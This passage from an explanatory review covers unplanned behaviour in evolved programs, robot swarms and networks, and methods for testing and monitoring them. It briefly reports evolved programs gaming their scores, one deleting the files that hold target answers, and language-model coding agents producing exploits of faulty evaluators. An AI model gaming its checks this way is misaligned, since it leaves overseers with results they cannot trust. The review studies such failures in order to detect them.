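| Expected | A group of computer clocks keeps the right time even when one of them fails | Evolved programs fill up with useless code |
| Unexpected | A digital organism counts its steps and stops exactly at the end of a trail | An evolved program deletes the files that hold the target answers |

In the clock example, each computer regularly sends its clock reading to all the others, works out a common time even if a few readings are wrong, and corrects its own clock. The total number of clocks must be more than three times the number of faulty ones, so four clocks can tolerate one fault. No single clock can do this, but it doesn't surprise engineers because they design the group to do it.

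A behaviour can also become expected while remaining just as harmful. Suppose one kind of program in a booking system takes exclusive control of the payment records and then of the seat records, while another kind takes them in the opposite order. Each kind runs well without the other. But if one program holds the payment records while the other holds the seat records, each waits forever for the other to finish. Kopetz and colleagues describe how this fault, called deadlock, at first puzzled people who ran several programs at once. A full explanation came around 1970, and computing students now learn how to deal with it. When deadlock does occur, it still stops the booking system from selling seats.

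These cases show that a surprising result can be good or bad, but not that both are equally likely. Ronald and Sipper may be right that extreme surprises in engineering are mostly nasty, at least for finished products. Engineers have already adjusted these products to their purpose, so a large change in behaviour is more likely to make them worse. Early in a search, when nothing works yet, there is more room for a large change to help.

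### Four questions about an unplanned result

A designer therefore needs other grounds for calling an unplanned result benign. The cases suggest four questions:

1. Does the result serve the purpose, and not only the score?
2. Does it damage anything that the score leaves out?
3. Does it hold under the conditions of use?
4. If the judgement is wrong, can somebody undo the damage?

These working criteria are drawn from the cases and are not an established standard. A crude exploit may fail several at once, so the clearest test of each criterion is a case that meets all the others.

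One way to judge a surprise is by whether it serves the system's purpose. In the video game NERO, released in 2005, simulated robots evolved while people played, and players put up walls to teach them to find their way around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the software the game ran on. The wiggle did no damage, would have kept working in the released game if the bug had stayed, and could have been fixed at any time. The developers removed it because it defeated the purpose of the walls, which was to teach navigation.

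A 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin shows why damage that the score doesn't measure matters. Students entered programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If the purpose was to win the tournament, the move achieved it under the tournament's conditions, and the students could restart their programs. But the score counted only wins and ignored the crashes, and the same move would be an attack if used against a program doing important work.

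Whether the behaviour of Thompson's evolved circuit was a pleasant or harmful surprise depends on the conditions in which the circuit is used. It did its job, damaged nothing and was easy to replace, but it was reliable only near the temperatures at which it had evolved.

A change of orbit made the first evolved antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites unsuitable, but the engineers could replace it because it was still on the ground. They could not have done so after launch. A designer can be less sure of the other three answers when a result can be undone, although reversibility does not make the result better. For example, a quick check may be enough for a simulated gait that the experimenter can delete.

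### Whose purpose counts

Whether a surprise is pleasant or harmful also depends on whose purpose it serves. Feldt's evolved controllers were useless for braking aircraft but valuable to anyone maintaining the simulator, because they exposed an overflow error in it.

In *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*, Denzinger searches for such faults deliberately. The program evolves sequences of actions for simulated attackers and scores them by how close they bring the tested system to behaviour the tester does not want. The tester counts a sequence that breaks the system as a success, although it is bad news for the system's author.

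People can also disagree about a result even when the software is not at fault. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that looked for food, avoided poison and could signal with a blue light. Under conditions that favoured competition, some robots lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. In other runs, some robots signalled at the poison after their competitors had come to treat blue as a sign of food. These results were interesting to researchers studying how communication evolves, but an owner who wanted the robots to share food would have called them failures.

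Whether a surprise is pleasant or harmful depends on the purpose it is judged against, but the judgement is not arbitrary. Once someone has stated the purpose and the conditions, whether a controller stops an aircraft safely is a question of fact. The purposes that count should also include those of people who use the result or have to live with it. A pilot landing on a carrier has more at stake than the people who wrote the controller or maintain the simulator.

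### Trouble for the engineer and trouble for the customer

Ronald and Sipper distinguish two kinds of trouble that emergent methods can cause. Engineering difficulties arise during design, and the customer doesn't see them. For example, an evolutionary search may need several runs, expensive computing and tuning by hand, and may still fail. Behavioural anomalies arise in the finished product, where they can embarrass the company, lead to lawsuits or kill people. One example they give is the Apple Newton, a hand-held computer whose handwriting recognition became a national joke through a comic strip.

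Either kind of trouble can occur without the other. An evolutionary program that packs goods on a pallet may take an unpredictable amount of time to finish, but anyone can understand and use the packing it produces. A program that distributes requests among web servers may be well made and effective on most days, yet perform very badly when the servers are saturated.

Ronald and Sipper propose using their emergence test before a product goes on sale. A conventionally engineered product would need only minimal testing, because well-understood theory shows where it should work. If the technology was found to be emergent, its testing would be strictly reviewed before the company approved production. Engineers would then have to find and fix some anomalies that would otherwise have ended up in the product.

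More testing is sensible, but surprise is a poor way to decide which products need it. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère stopped counting flocking as emergent once it had become familiar, so a swarm controller could avoid review just because engineers had got used to it. Conventional products can also fail badly, and some of the TLS libraries, though written by hand, contained hidden routes around their security checks. A company that asked how much damage a failure could do, and whether anybody could undo it, would have reason to review both the swarm controller and the libraries.

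### Emergent misbehaviour in networks

Computer networks can produce harmful surprises even though people, not evolutionary searches, write their rules. In 2006, Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* called for research into "emergent misbehavior", meaning unwanted behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its components. Mogul expected it to become more common as software grew more complex, connected and widely distributed. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* observes that Mogul's examples mostly concern poor performance or unfair service, and less often outright failure.

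Routers, the machines that direct data through a network, act on local information, like the members of a swarm. Many send regular messages to keep one another's lists of routes up to date. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) describe routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988 that each sent a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all of them were sending at the same time. Network designers had usually assumed that routers started at different moments would spread these messages evenly over time.

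In Floyd and Jacobson's model, a router resets its timer only after it has prepared its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. Suppose each of these tasks takes 0.11 seconds, router A's timer runs out at time 0, and B's runs out 0.05 seconds later. Each router has two messages to deal with, its own and the other's, so both finish at 0.22 seconds and reset their timers together. A pair also takes slightly longer over each round than a single router does, so it drifts later until it meets a third router, which joins in the same way.

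Random variations in the timers can separate the routers again. Which effect is stronger depends on the number of routers, and adding just one can turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic, so an engineer who tested a network just below the threshold would see no sign of the problem. Floyd and Jacobson recommend deliberately adding randomness to the timers, but the amount needed is surprisingly large. Routers at the Xerox PARC research centre took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, and would have had to vary their timers by at least a second.

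Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronised routing messages had disrupted the Internet. In May 1992 they sent test packets to Harvard and MIT, and at least 3% were lost in every run. On the route to MIT, the losses recurred every 90 seconds. The routing updates themselves worked, but routers in New England were failing to forward other people's traffic while they processed large updates. A change to the routers' software solved the problem. It is unclear whether synchronisation had contributed.

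A useful rule can also become harmful under heavy load. In a case from LibreTexts' *War Stories*, computers repeated a request when a file server took too long to answer. This helps when a message has been lost. But when the server was overloaded, it processed the repeated requests as new ones, which lengthened the queue and caused more computers to repeat their requests.

Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a collection of student reviews of Mogul's paper, questions whether emergent misbehaviour differs from an ordinary design fault. Software has an author who can usually see the whole system, so failing to foresee its behaviour may mean the author built it badly. Gomez is right about responsibility, since calling a fault emergent neither excuses it nor makes it less harmful. But the label can help an engineer look for the cause in the interactions between components. Each router at Berkeley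 could follow its program correctly while the group synchronised, so testing the routers one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Floyd and Jacobson also warn that fixing one instance without adding randomness is likely to make another appear.

### How much harm is on record

These sources document little real-world harm from evolutionary search or robot swarms. Researchers lost time, some files and, in one case, a collaboration because of the exploits that Lehman and colleagues collected, but none of the anecdotes involves an injury. The swarm failures described earlier happened in simulations and experiments.

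How much harm automata have caused depends on what counts as an automaton. Automata learning has found exploitable security flaws in widely used products and on live servers, although the studies described earlier do not report losses from attacks. In the broad sense, every real program is a finite automaton, so almost any software failure would count, and the total would be no use for judging automata as a design method.

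The most serious cases in this literature come from other kinds of system. Rushby's examples include power blackouts, US aircraft accidentally shooting down US helicopters in Iraq, and the Überlingen mid-air collision, though Rushby attributes none of them to evolved designs or swarms. Kopetz and colleagues discuss the stock market's Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell sharply within minutes and then partly recovered. Human traders and trading programs were responding to one another through prices, somewhat as ants do through trails, but they were not simple agents following a common rule. Investigators could not reconstruct the exact sequence of trades.

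The short record of harm is only weak evidence that evolved designs and swarms are safe. None of these works counts harm by method or compares it with how widely people use each method. A method that people use mostly in laboratories has had few opportunities to hurt anyone.

### Whether useful surprises require harmful ones

Ronald and Sipper call reliability problems an "unavoidable consequence" of wanting machines to do things that people can recognise but not specify. The claim that useful surprises cannot be had without harmful ones can be set out in five steps:

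1. People use evolutionary search and swarms to get results that they could not have specified in advance.
2. The search or the local rules will exclude harmful results only if somebody has built in a way to exclude them.
3. Nobody can list everything that might count as harm.
4. Nobody can predict in general whether a system will ever do a particular harmful thing.
5. Therefore, a method that produces useful surprises will sometimes produce harmful ones too.

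The cases, such as the lens more than 20 metres thick, support the first three steps, at least for complicated tasks. Denzinger cites theoretical results for the fourth step, but adds that prediction is possible in special cases. A designer can choose to work within such a case, for instance by using a controller with only a few states.

The conclusion also fails to distinguish between producing a harmful candidate and using it. In Ronald and Sipper's own pallet example, the search may try thousands of bad packings, but a person can inspect the final one before anyone loads the pallet. Likewise, a mathematician can let a program search freely if a reliable checker rejects every invalid object.

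Those who prefer to constrain a design from the start add that engineers can rule out whole classes of harm without predicting each one. Rushby recommends strict separation, so that one component cannot write into another's memory or take all the processor's time, and monitors that shut down a component when it violates a requirement. One student reviewer of Mogul's paper goes further, arguing that a system should be correct if its builders have properly verified its parts and how they fit together.

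Rushby explains why even a verified system can fail. Engineers may prove that a system has properties P, Q and R, but it may still lack property S, which nobody thought to require. Or they may prove that component A works with B and with C, but overlook a way in which C can disturb A and B. According to Rushby, this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Components can also affect one another physically. Rushby's example is Concorde, where a burst tyre could damage a fuel tank however well the computers were separated from one another.

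Kopetz and colleagues propose an independent monitor for harms nobody has foreseen. It would track the system's state, without relying on knowledge of how the system works, and act when the state departed from what was intended. They believe a fast enough monitor could have prevented the Flash Crash by halting trading. That is plausible but untested, and somebody would still have to decide in advance which departures should stop the market.

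The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, because some tasks allow a complete check of every result before use. It is more convincing where nobody can state all the requirements, since a constraint excludes only the kinds of harm it covers. Constraints can also exclude useful surprises. For example, a rule allowing only standard digital designs would have excluded Thompson's circuit.

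## Testing for harmful behaviour before release

A test, like a constraint, covers only the kinds of harm its designer included. The tester needs a test oracle, a rule that a person or program uses to decide whether an observed behaviour is acceptable. This rule is easy to write for a sorting program, which has one right answer for each input. But a swarm can do its job in many ways that nobody has imagined, so the tester cannot check each run against a list of acceptable behaviours.

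### Deciding what counts as a failure

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into four parts: the situation beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the situation afterwards. The expected outcome is hard to write for a robot because its surroundings vary continuously. The review uses the example of a restaurant robot that takes orders and clears tables. Nobody could write down the correct path from the kitchen to a table for every arrangement of chairs and customers. But two of the robot's requirements apply to any path: it must not crash into people or go faster than 0.8 metres per second. A program can check both against a recording of any run, even if the robot does something nobody foresaw.

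Such an oracle only sets limits on behaviour. It would accept a robot that reached the table backwards and in loops, but also one that never left the kitchen. The tester therefore also needs rules about what must eventually happen, for example that every order reaches its table. Engineers call these rules liveness properties, to distinguish them from safety properties, which state what must never happen.

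With several robots, the tester also cannot calculate in advance how they will respond to one another. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Haxthausen, 2026) describes a language for writing tests of such groups. The tester states what should happen in a scenario, and a program chooses the next test step while the robots are running. Robots can join or drop out during the test. The tools are still a prototype, which Haxthausen demonstrates on a simulated salvage mission.

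The rules for a swarm also have to describe how the group behaves. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that existing international standards for robots deal with individual machines and do not cover hazards that arise only in the swarm as a whole. AERoS is a six-stage process for building the case that a swarm is safe. The stages are setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, specifying the test data, designing the behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. Engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

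In the example, robots store and fetch guests' jackets in a cloakroom at a public event. In the second stage, the engineers choose, for each hazard, a quantity that a computer can record and set a threshold that the robots could realistically meet.

| What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hard collisions | Fewer than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day of faultless operation |
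| Robots obstruct the floor | At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area (stationary means not having moved for more than 10 seconds) |
| One robot gets stuck | Every robot outside the delivery area moves at least once every 100 seconds |
| A robot hurts a guest | Speed below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest |
| Radios fail | If 10% of the robots lose communication, the number of stationary robots rises by less than 10% |

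Many of the requirements have separate versions for faultless operation, tolerable faults and the worst case. For example, the second version of the rule about stationary robots requires fewer than 20% of the robots to be stationary. In a swarm of 50, the first version allows up to four stationary robots and the second allows up to nine. In a swarm of five, neither version allows any, because one robot is 20% of the swarm. An engineer who copies a percentage to a swarm of a different size may therefore change the rule unintentionally.

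A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the team tried all except one in simulation, but they did not work through the whole process. The list also depends on somebody thinking of each hazard. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention blocked paths as a hazard, yet none of their example requirements covers a fire exit. In a study the next year, many of the same researchers added a rule about the fire exit, which the robots broke.

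### Letting evolution look for the worst case

Once a rule is measurable, a computer can search for situations in which the system breaks it. Most random situations are easy, so a tester who relies on them may run thousands of simulations without finding a serious failure. Search-based testing instead uses evolutionary search to generate test situations, giving higher fitness to those in which the system performs worse.

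In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) used this method on ten simulated robots with flocking rules based on Reynolds's boids. The robots had to stay together while crossing a room six metres square from one corner to a light in the opposite corner. Each candidate was a layout of obstacles, and five numbers described each obstacle: two for position and one each for length, width and orientation. The program rejected any layout with no clear path to the light. Otherwise, a layout could have scored highly just by walling off the light.

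Two measures told the program how well the robots were flocking. The first is alignment:

ψ = |e<sup>iθ<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>iθ<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>iθ<sub>N</sub></sup>| / N

where θ<sub>n</sub> is the direction that robot n faces. In effect, the program draws an arrow of length 1 for each robot, averages the arrows and measures the length of the result. If all ten robots face the same way, ψ is 1. If one of them turns to face the opposite way, it falls to 0.8, and if five do, it falls to 0.

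The second measure is clustering. Two robots belong to the same cluster if they are less than a set distance apart, or if a chain of robots with gaps shorter than that distance connects them. If p<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of the robots in cluster i, the measure is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 when all the robots are together, about 0.47 when one robot has left the other nine, and 1 when the group has split into two groups of five. The program combined alignment and clustering into a fitness score from 0 (perfect flocking) to 1 (total failure). Robots that missed the time limit or reached the light separately also counted as a total failure.

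Wei and colleagues first compared how severe the failures were. They generated 5,000 random layouts and gave the evolutionary search the same number of simulations, which produced 100 evolved layouts. They then compared these with a random sample of 100 from the 5,000. The evolved layouts were clearly harder, and about three-quarters of them scored higher than three-quarters of the random ones.

This comparison favours evolution. The 100 evolved layouts had survived many rounds of selection for difficulty, whereas the other 100 were typical random layouts. A tester who ran 5,000 random simulations would look at the hardest 100, so those would have made a fairer comparison.

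A separate experiment, on the variety of failures, gives better evidence. When the swarm split, the program classified the failure by whether the slower part was moving at less than half the speed of the faster one, and by the angle between their directions. The angles were divided into ten ranges, which made 20 possible types of failure. Over 8,000 simulations for each method, evolution found 17 types, including all 9 that random testing found. A group needed at least five robots to count as a swarm. When Wei and colleagues changed this minimum to three or seven, the counts changed, but evolution still found every type that random testing found.

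The 20 types are defined by how a swarm splits. Two groups that part at 35 degrees and two that part at 45 degrees count as different types, although the same fault may have caused both. Evolution therefore produced a wider range of failures, but it may not have found nearly twice as many faults.

Someone has to examine the failures to find their causes. Wei (2018) did this in a thesis also called *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, for flocking and two further tasks, ant-like foraging and dividing a transport job into stages. Some of the foraging and transport failures involved robots trapped behind obstacles. Wei used the failures in all three tasks to improve the robots' rules.

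Wei found suitable measures by trial and error. The thesis replaces the clustering measure with the proportion of robots still in the swarm at the end, because the new combination of measures described flocking more accurately. Wei left sensor noise and broken robots out of the simulations so that any failure could be traced to the control rules, but acknowledges that this may widen the reality gap. The method would also have missed the partly failed robots that held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm.

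Evolution can also control the other agents a system has to deal with. In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, Kidney and Denzinger tested a program that students had written for a simulated earthquake. Its two agents had to dig out survivors, some of whom could be freed only if two or more agents dug at once. The tester controlled two other agents in the same small world. Evolution chose the fixed sequence of actions they followed, one for each of 50 rounds.

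Kidney and Denzinger ran the search with two opposite aims. In one version, the tester's agents scored well if they stayed near the students' agents and the students' team rescued many survivors. In the other, they scored well if the students' team rescued few. The table gives the students' points in three specially designed worlds and three random ones.

| World | Students' team alone | With a second copy of itself (better of the two scores) | With evolved helpers | With evolved opponents |
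|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

The recordings of the first and third special worlds are stronger evidence of a fault in the students' program than a low score, which can result from an opponent getting in the way. When an opponent came near, the students' agents did not try to dig out survivors they could have freed alone. Later they stopped doing anything, although they had enough time and energy for more rescues. In the other worlds, they detected that no help was coming and carried on alone.

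Each search took about five hours, even with only ten generations of seven candidates. A search this small may well have missed worse opponents and better helpers, so the true range of scores may be wider than the table shows. The tester's agents were also much simpler than the agents they defeated. Kidney and Denzinger explain that a tester's agent has to produce only one situation, while the tested program has to cope with all of them.

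A search for a system's worst behaviour needs a fair standard to compare that behaviour with. In *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009) tested a delivery system in which each waiting parcel spreads a simulated scent and vehicles choose their next job from the scents they detect. An evolutionary algorithm generated sets of parcels and the times at which the system learned of them. It scored each set by how much further the vehicles travelled than on the best route the researchers' program could find. With four or more parcels, the vehicles travelled about 3.5 times as far as on that route, on average. In one four-parcel case they travelled 76.2 units, compared with 15.3 on the best route.

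Part of that difference comes from a fault in coordination. Twice in this case, a vehicle set out for a parcel and turned back because the other vehicle had claimed it first. But the best route also served the parcels in the reverse of the order in which they were announced, so no dispatcher could have chosen it without knowing the future. Hudson and colleagues say the basic problem is that the system cannot look ahead. A comparison with another method that also received the announcements one at a time would show how much of the waste the vehicles' rules caused.

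### Checking every state of a model

Any failure that search-based testing finds is real, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none may have missed situations worse than those it tried. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly, and survey mathematical methods that can add to the evidence.

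One of these methods is model checking, an automatic check of whether every reachable state of a formal model satisfies a stated property. The engineer writes the model, or sometimes obtains it by automata learning. In the simplest case, the program marks every reachable state and looks for one that violates the property. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of states that led there, called a counterexample. If it finds none, the property holds for every possible run of the model, including runs that no tester would have thought of. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can also calculate how likely a violation is.

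The main obstacle is the number of states. If each robot can be in any of six states, N robots have 6<sup>N</sup> joint states. An engineer can shrink the model by recording only how many robots are in each state, which leaves

(N + 5 choose 5)

possibilities. To see why, imagine N robots in a row with five dividers placed among them. The robots before the first divider are in the first state, those between the first and second dividers are in the second, and so on. Each arrangement corresponds to one set of counts.

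| Robots | Joint states | Sets of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 20 | about 3.7 quadrillion | 53,130 |

This model counts how many robots are in each state but doesn't track individual robots. If exactly one robot is stationary at every moment of the day, five robots may be taking turns to pause, or one may have been stuck since morning. The counts are the same in both cases, so the model cannot check the AERoS rule that every robot must move at least once every 100 seconds.

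Counting the robots in each state also discards their positions. Two robots in an "avoiding collision" state may be in the middle of the floor or in front of a fire exit. The missing positions also affect the predictions, because robots that are close together are more likely to have to avoid each other again. The counts predict the next step exactly only if the robots are identical and their positions make no difference. Otherwise, the model replaces position with an average probability of meeting another robot.

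A more detailed model includes the physical quantities that change continuously. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) studied robots that synchronise their flashes. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily. When the clock reaches a threshold, the robot flashes and the clock returns to zero. Whenever one robot flashes, every other robot multiplies its clock by a fixed number slightly above 1, so it flashes sooner. After enough flashes, all the clocks agree, although no rule explicitly requires this.

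In the most direct version of this model, two robots together have 6 possible transitions, four have 164 and eight have 58,728. A better description of the same behaviour reduced the figure for eight robots to 1,032. After further improvements, Schupp and colleagues proved in just under four minutes of computing that 280 robots would synchronise.

That proof assumed that each clock's exact starting value was known. Since nothing afterwards was random, a single careful simulation would give much the same information. The advantage of a proof is that it can cover a whole range of starting values at once. When each clock could start anywhere within a range of only 1% of its cycle, the program succeeded with two robots, but with three it reached its one-minute time limit. A longer limit might have helped, but the number of cases to examine was growing very quickly.

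### A cloakroom with a fire exit

A simulation, a formal model and a physical trial each leave something out, so engineers can use all three and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did this at the University of Bristol for a small version of the cloakroom. They put five round robots, each 25 centimetres across, on a floor 3.7 metres square with three carriers, platforms for holding jackets. The robots started near the right-hand wall and wandered at random until they found a carrier. They then lifted it from below and wandered until they reached the delivery area along the same wall.

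A fire exit stood in the opposite corner. The researchers marked out a red zone in front of it, 85 centimetres wide and 185 centimetres long, and a 50-centimetre-wide amber zone around that as a buffer. No robot was allowed in the red zone, and no more than one was allowed in the amber zone at a time. They also kept the AERoS rule that fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area.

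They tested the rules on two simulators and on real robots. In the simple simulator, the carriers were circles, robots always recognised objects correctly, and each carrier was removed on delivery. The detailed simulator modelled friction, collisions and noise, and ran the same code as the physical robots. Every trial lasted 200 seconds.

| | Trials | Robot in the red zone | More than one robot in the amber zone | One robot in the amber zone |
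|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | 14 seconds | – | – |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | 46 seconds | 11 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Physical robots | 5 | 73 seconds | 44 seconds | 80 seconds |

The first figure comes from a formal model built from the simple simulations. In that model, a robot was in the red zone during 14 of the 200 one-second steps. The other figures are averages per trial.

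The robots broke the fire-exit rule in all three kinds of test, so the design was unacceptable by every measure. Abeywickrama and colleagues say this consistency helps a developer to justify the cost of changing the design. But the size of the problem varied between tests. If the rule had allowed a robot to be in the red zone for up to a minute per trial, the average result would have passed in both simulations and failed in reality.

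The formal model had six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a collision-avoidance state for each of these. It counted robots instead of tracking them individually, so it could not represent the fire exit on its own. To include the exit, the researchers recorded at each step of the simulations whether any robot was in the red or amber zone. They also took the state probabilities from the simulations, averaged them over the trials and sorted them into five levels. They then used PRISM to check about 55 properties.

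One property was that no robot is ever in the red zone. PRISM found a violation at step 11 of 200 in the model based on the simple simulations. The rule about stationary robots failed too. PRISM also confirmed that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding collisions than working. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could leave robots busy without making progress, and propose random time limits on avoidance.

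Although the model checker examines every path through its model, these models summarised earlier simulations. The check could organise the evidence and calculate probabilities, but it could not reveal a danger that had never occurred in those simulations. Averaging may also have hidden rare events. Model checking gives more independent evidence when the engineer builds the model from the robots' program rather than from recorded behaviour.

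The comparison of 46 seconds with 73 is also uncertain. It rests on ten simulated and five physical trials, in which the robots moved partly at random. Ceiling cameras tracked the physical robots by reflective markers and could lose a robot when it was under a carrier. Position data were available for 79% to 90% of the recorded time, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. The researchers considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out how much of the difference was due to chance.

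Abeywickrama and colleagues chose their rules as examples of group behaviour that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone. For the red zone, however, a floor plan and a rough calculation come close. The zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly and independently, the chance that at least one was in the zone at a given moment would be

1 − 0.885<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.46

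or about 91 seconds in a 200-second trial. The real figure should be lower, since the robots start on the far side and return there with their carriers. Nothing in their program told them to keep away from the exit. The researchers suggest placing a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it, but they have not tested this change.

The study also improved the design before any robot moved. In the first version of the simple simulation, a robot went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next one. The verification engineers noticed that a drop-off state was missing, and the designers added it.

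### Checks while the swarm is running

Physical tests of swarms are still uncommon. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reviewed 330 recent papers on controlling or checking groups of robots. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. A swarm in use is therefore likely to meet conditions that nobody tested. One response is to keep checking the swarm while it works and step in just before it breaks a rule.

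Phillips and colleagues built such a check for eight small drones and flew them outdoors. Every half second, each drone does the following:

1. It estimates its position and speed, allowing for errors in its satellite positioning.
2. It calculates a box that contains every place it could reach in the next four seconds.
3. It broadcasts the box by radio.
4. It compares its own box with those it receives from the others.
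5. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until an operator gives the all-clear.

The box is deliberately too large. If the calculation is right, two drones whose boxes do not overlap cannot collide during those four seconds. Drones whose boxes do overlap may still miss each other, so the method can raise false alarms. Dividing the four seconds into shorter steps reduces these by giving a tighter box, but the calculation takes longer. In one example, a calculation limited to a thousandth of a second predicted a possible collision, while one that took up to a twentieth of a second did not. The drones could spare about a two-hundredth of a second for the calculation.

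To test the system, an operator interrupted a normal flight and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 seconds in advance and avoided them all.

This is strong evidence that the method works for the fault the team created, but it gives less information about rare failures. If the system missed 2% of collisions, it would have about a 6% chance of detecting 140 in a row, assuming the attempts were independent. They were probably not fully independent, because several drones flew together and responded to the same order. Phillips and colleagues do not report how often the drones braked unnecessarily. That figure matters because a check that stopped the swarm every few minutes would also detect every collision, but most owners would turn it off.

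The weakest part was the radio. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. The researchers calculate that if a drone sends five messages, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.99

This assumes that each loss is independent, but a building or a burst of interference that blocks one message may well block the next four too. Messages also arrived late, usually by about half a second. The longest delay was almost 2.8 seconds, which leaves little more than a second of a four-second forecast. The drones' computers were fast enough to check nearly 4,000 neighbours, but the radio network would have been overloaded with far fewer. The team's earlier simulation had assumed perfect communication, so it could not have revealed these problems.

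A system that is checked during operation also needs a safe action to take when the check finds a problem. Braking works for these drones because a hovering drone is usually safe for a while. In the cloakroom, a robot that stopped as soon as it entered the red zone would block the fire exit, so its designer would have to make it stop before the zone or drive out of it.

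## Telling whether an unexpected result is benign

When a safety check stops a swarm, or a search returns an odd result, somebody has to find out whether the behaviour is harmful. One run is rarely enough to tell. The cases suggest seven steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the result | A passing fault in the hardware or the records | An exploit, which may repeat perfectly |
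| 2. Watch the behaviour as well as the score | Cheating that a person can see | A hidden cause, or a fault that shows only occasionally |
| 3. Look for the cause | Each suspect that the tester checks and clears | A cause that nobody suspects |
| 4. Remove parts and run it again | An explanation that relies on a part the system does not need | A role for parts that can replace one another |
| 5. Change the simulator or the inputs | Dependence on whatever the tester changed | Dependence on whatever stayed the same |
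| 6. Ask an expert in the subject | Results that break a rule missing from the score | Faults outside the expert's experience |
| 7. Release in stages | Frequent failures in real use | Rare failures, or slow ones |

### Working through the steps

Reproducing a result can mean rerunning the same candidate or the whole search. Pelleriti and colleagues tested an intermediate option with evolutionary coding agents. For each of 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and in the median case they reached 76% of its score. A tester who wants to study an odd program therefore has to save it, because the search may never produce it again. Even if a high score recurs, it may not be legitimate, since the same prompt and faulty evaluator can produce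 the same exploit.

Watching Krcah's jumping creatures showed that they were actually falling over. Software is harder to watch. Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space, has a viewer that follows one program as it executes its instructions, and it can also print the run line by line. If there are too many candidates to watch, a second language model can screen them for exploits, though it can make the errors described earlier. Even close watching can miss a rare fault, such as the occasional spikes in the output of Thompson's circuit.

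Researchers usually search for a cause by elimination, as when Feldt cleared the evolutionary program before blaming the aircraft simulator. When a system records its history, they can trace the cause more directly. Ofria and Wilke describe an experiment in their guide to Avida on a complex operation called EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit. When simpler operations also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved it. The researchers then traced each successful program's ancestors back to the mutation that first produced EQU. That mutation typically changed only one or two instructions, although the operation needed a median of 28.

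In three cases, the mutation just before the decisive one was harmful, cutting the replication rate by as much as half. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU, even though it had seemed to survive the mutation only by accident.

Removing one part at a time can mislead if two parts do the same job, because taking out either one changes nothing. The tester can remove parts in pairs, but the number of tests grows quickly. The 100 cells available to Thompson's circuit form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. At five seconds a test, testing every pair would take about seven hours, and testing every set of three would take more than nine days.

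Changing the inputs shows whether a result depends on the particular test. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on one problem, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, even though their public score had improved. Changing the simulator is a similar check, but two simulators can share a mistake. If both leave out the battery, their agreement is not evidence of how a robot moves when its battery is low.

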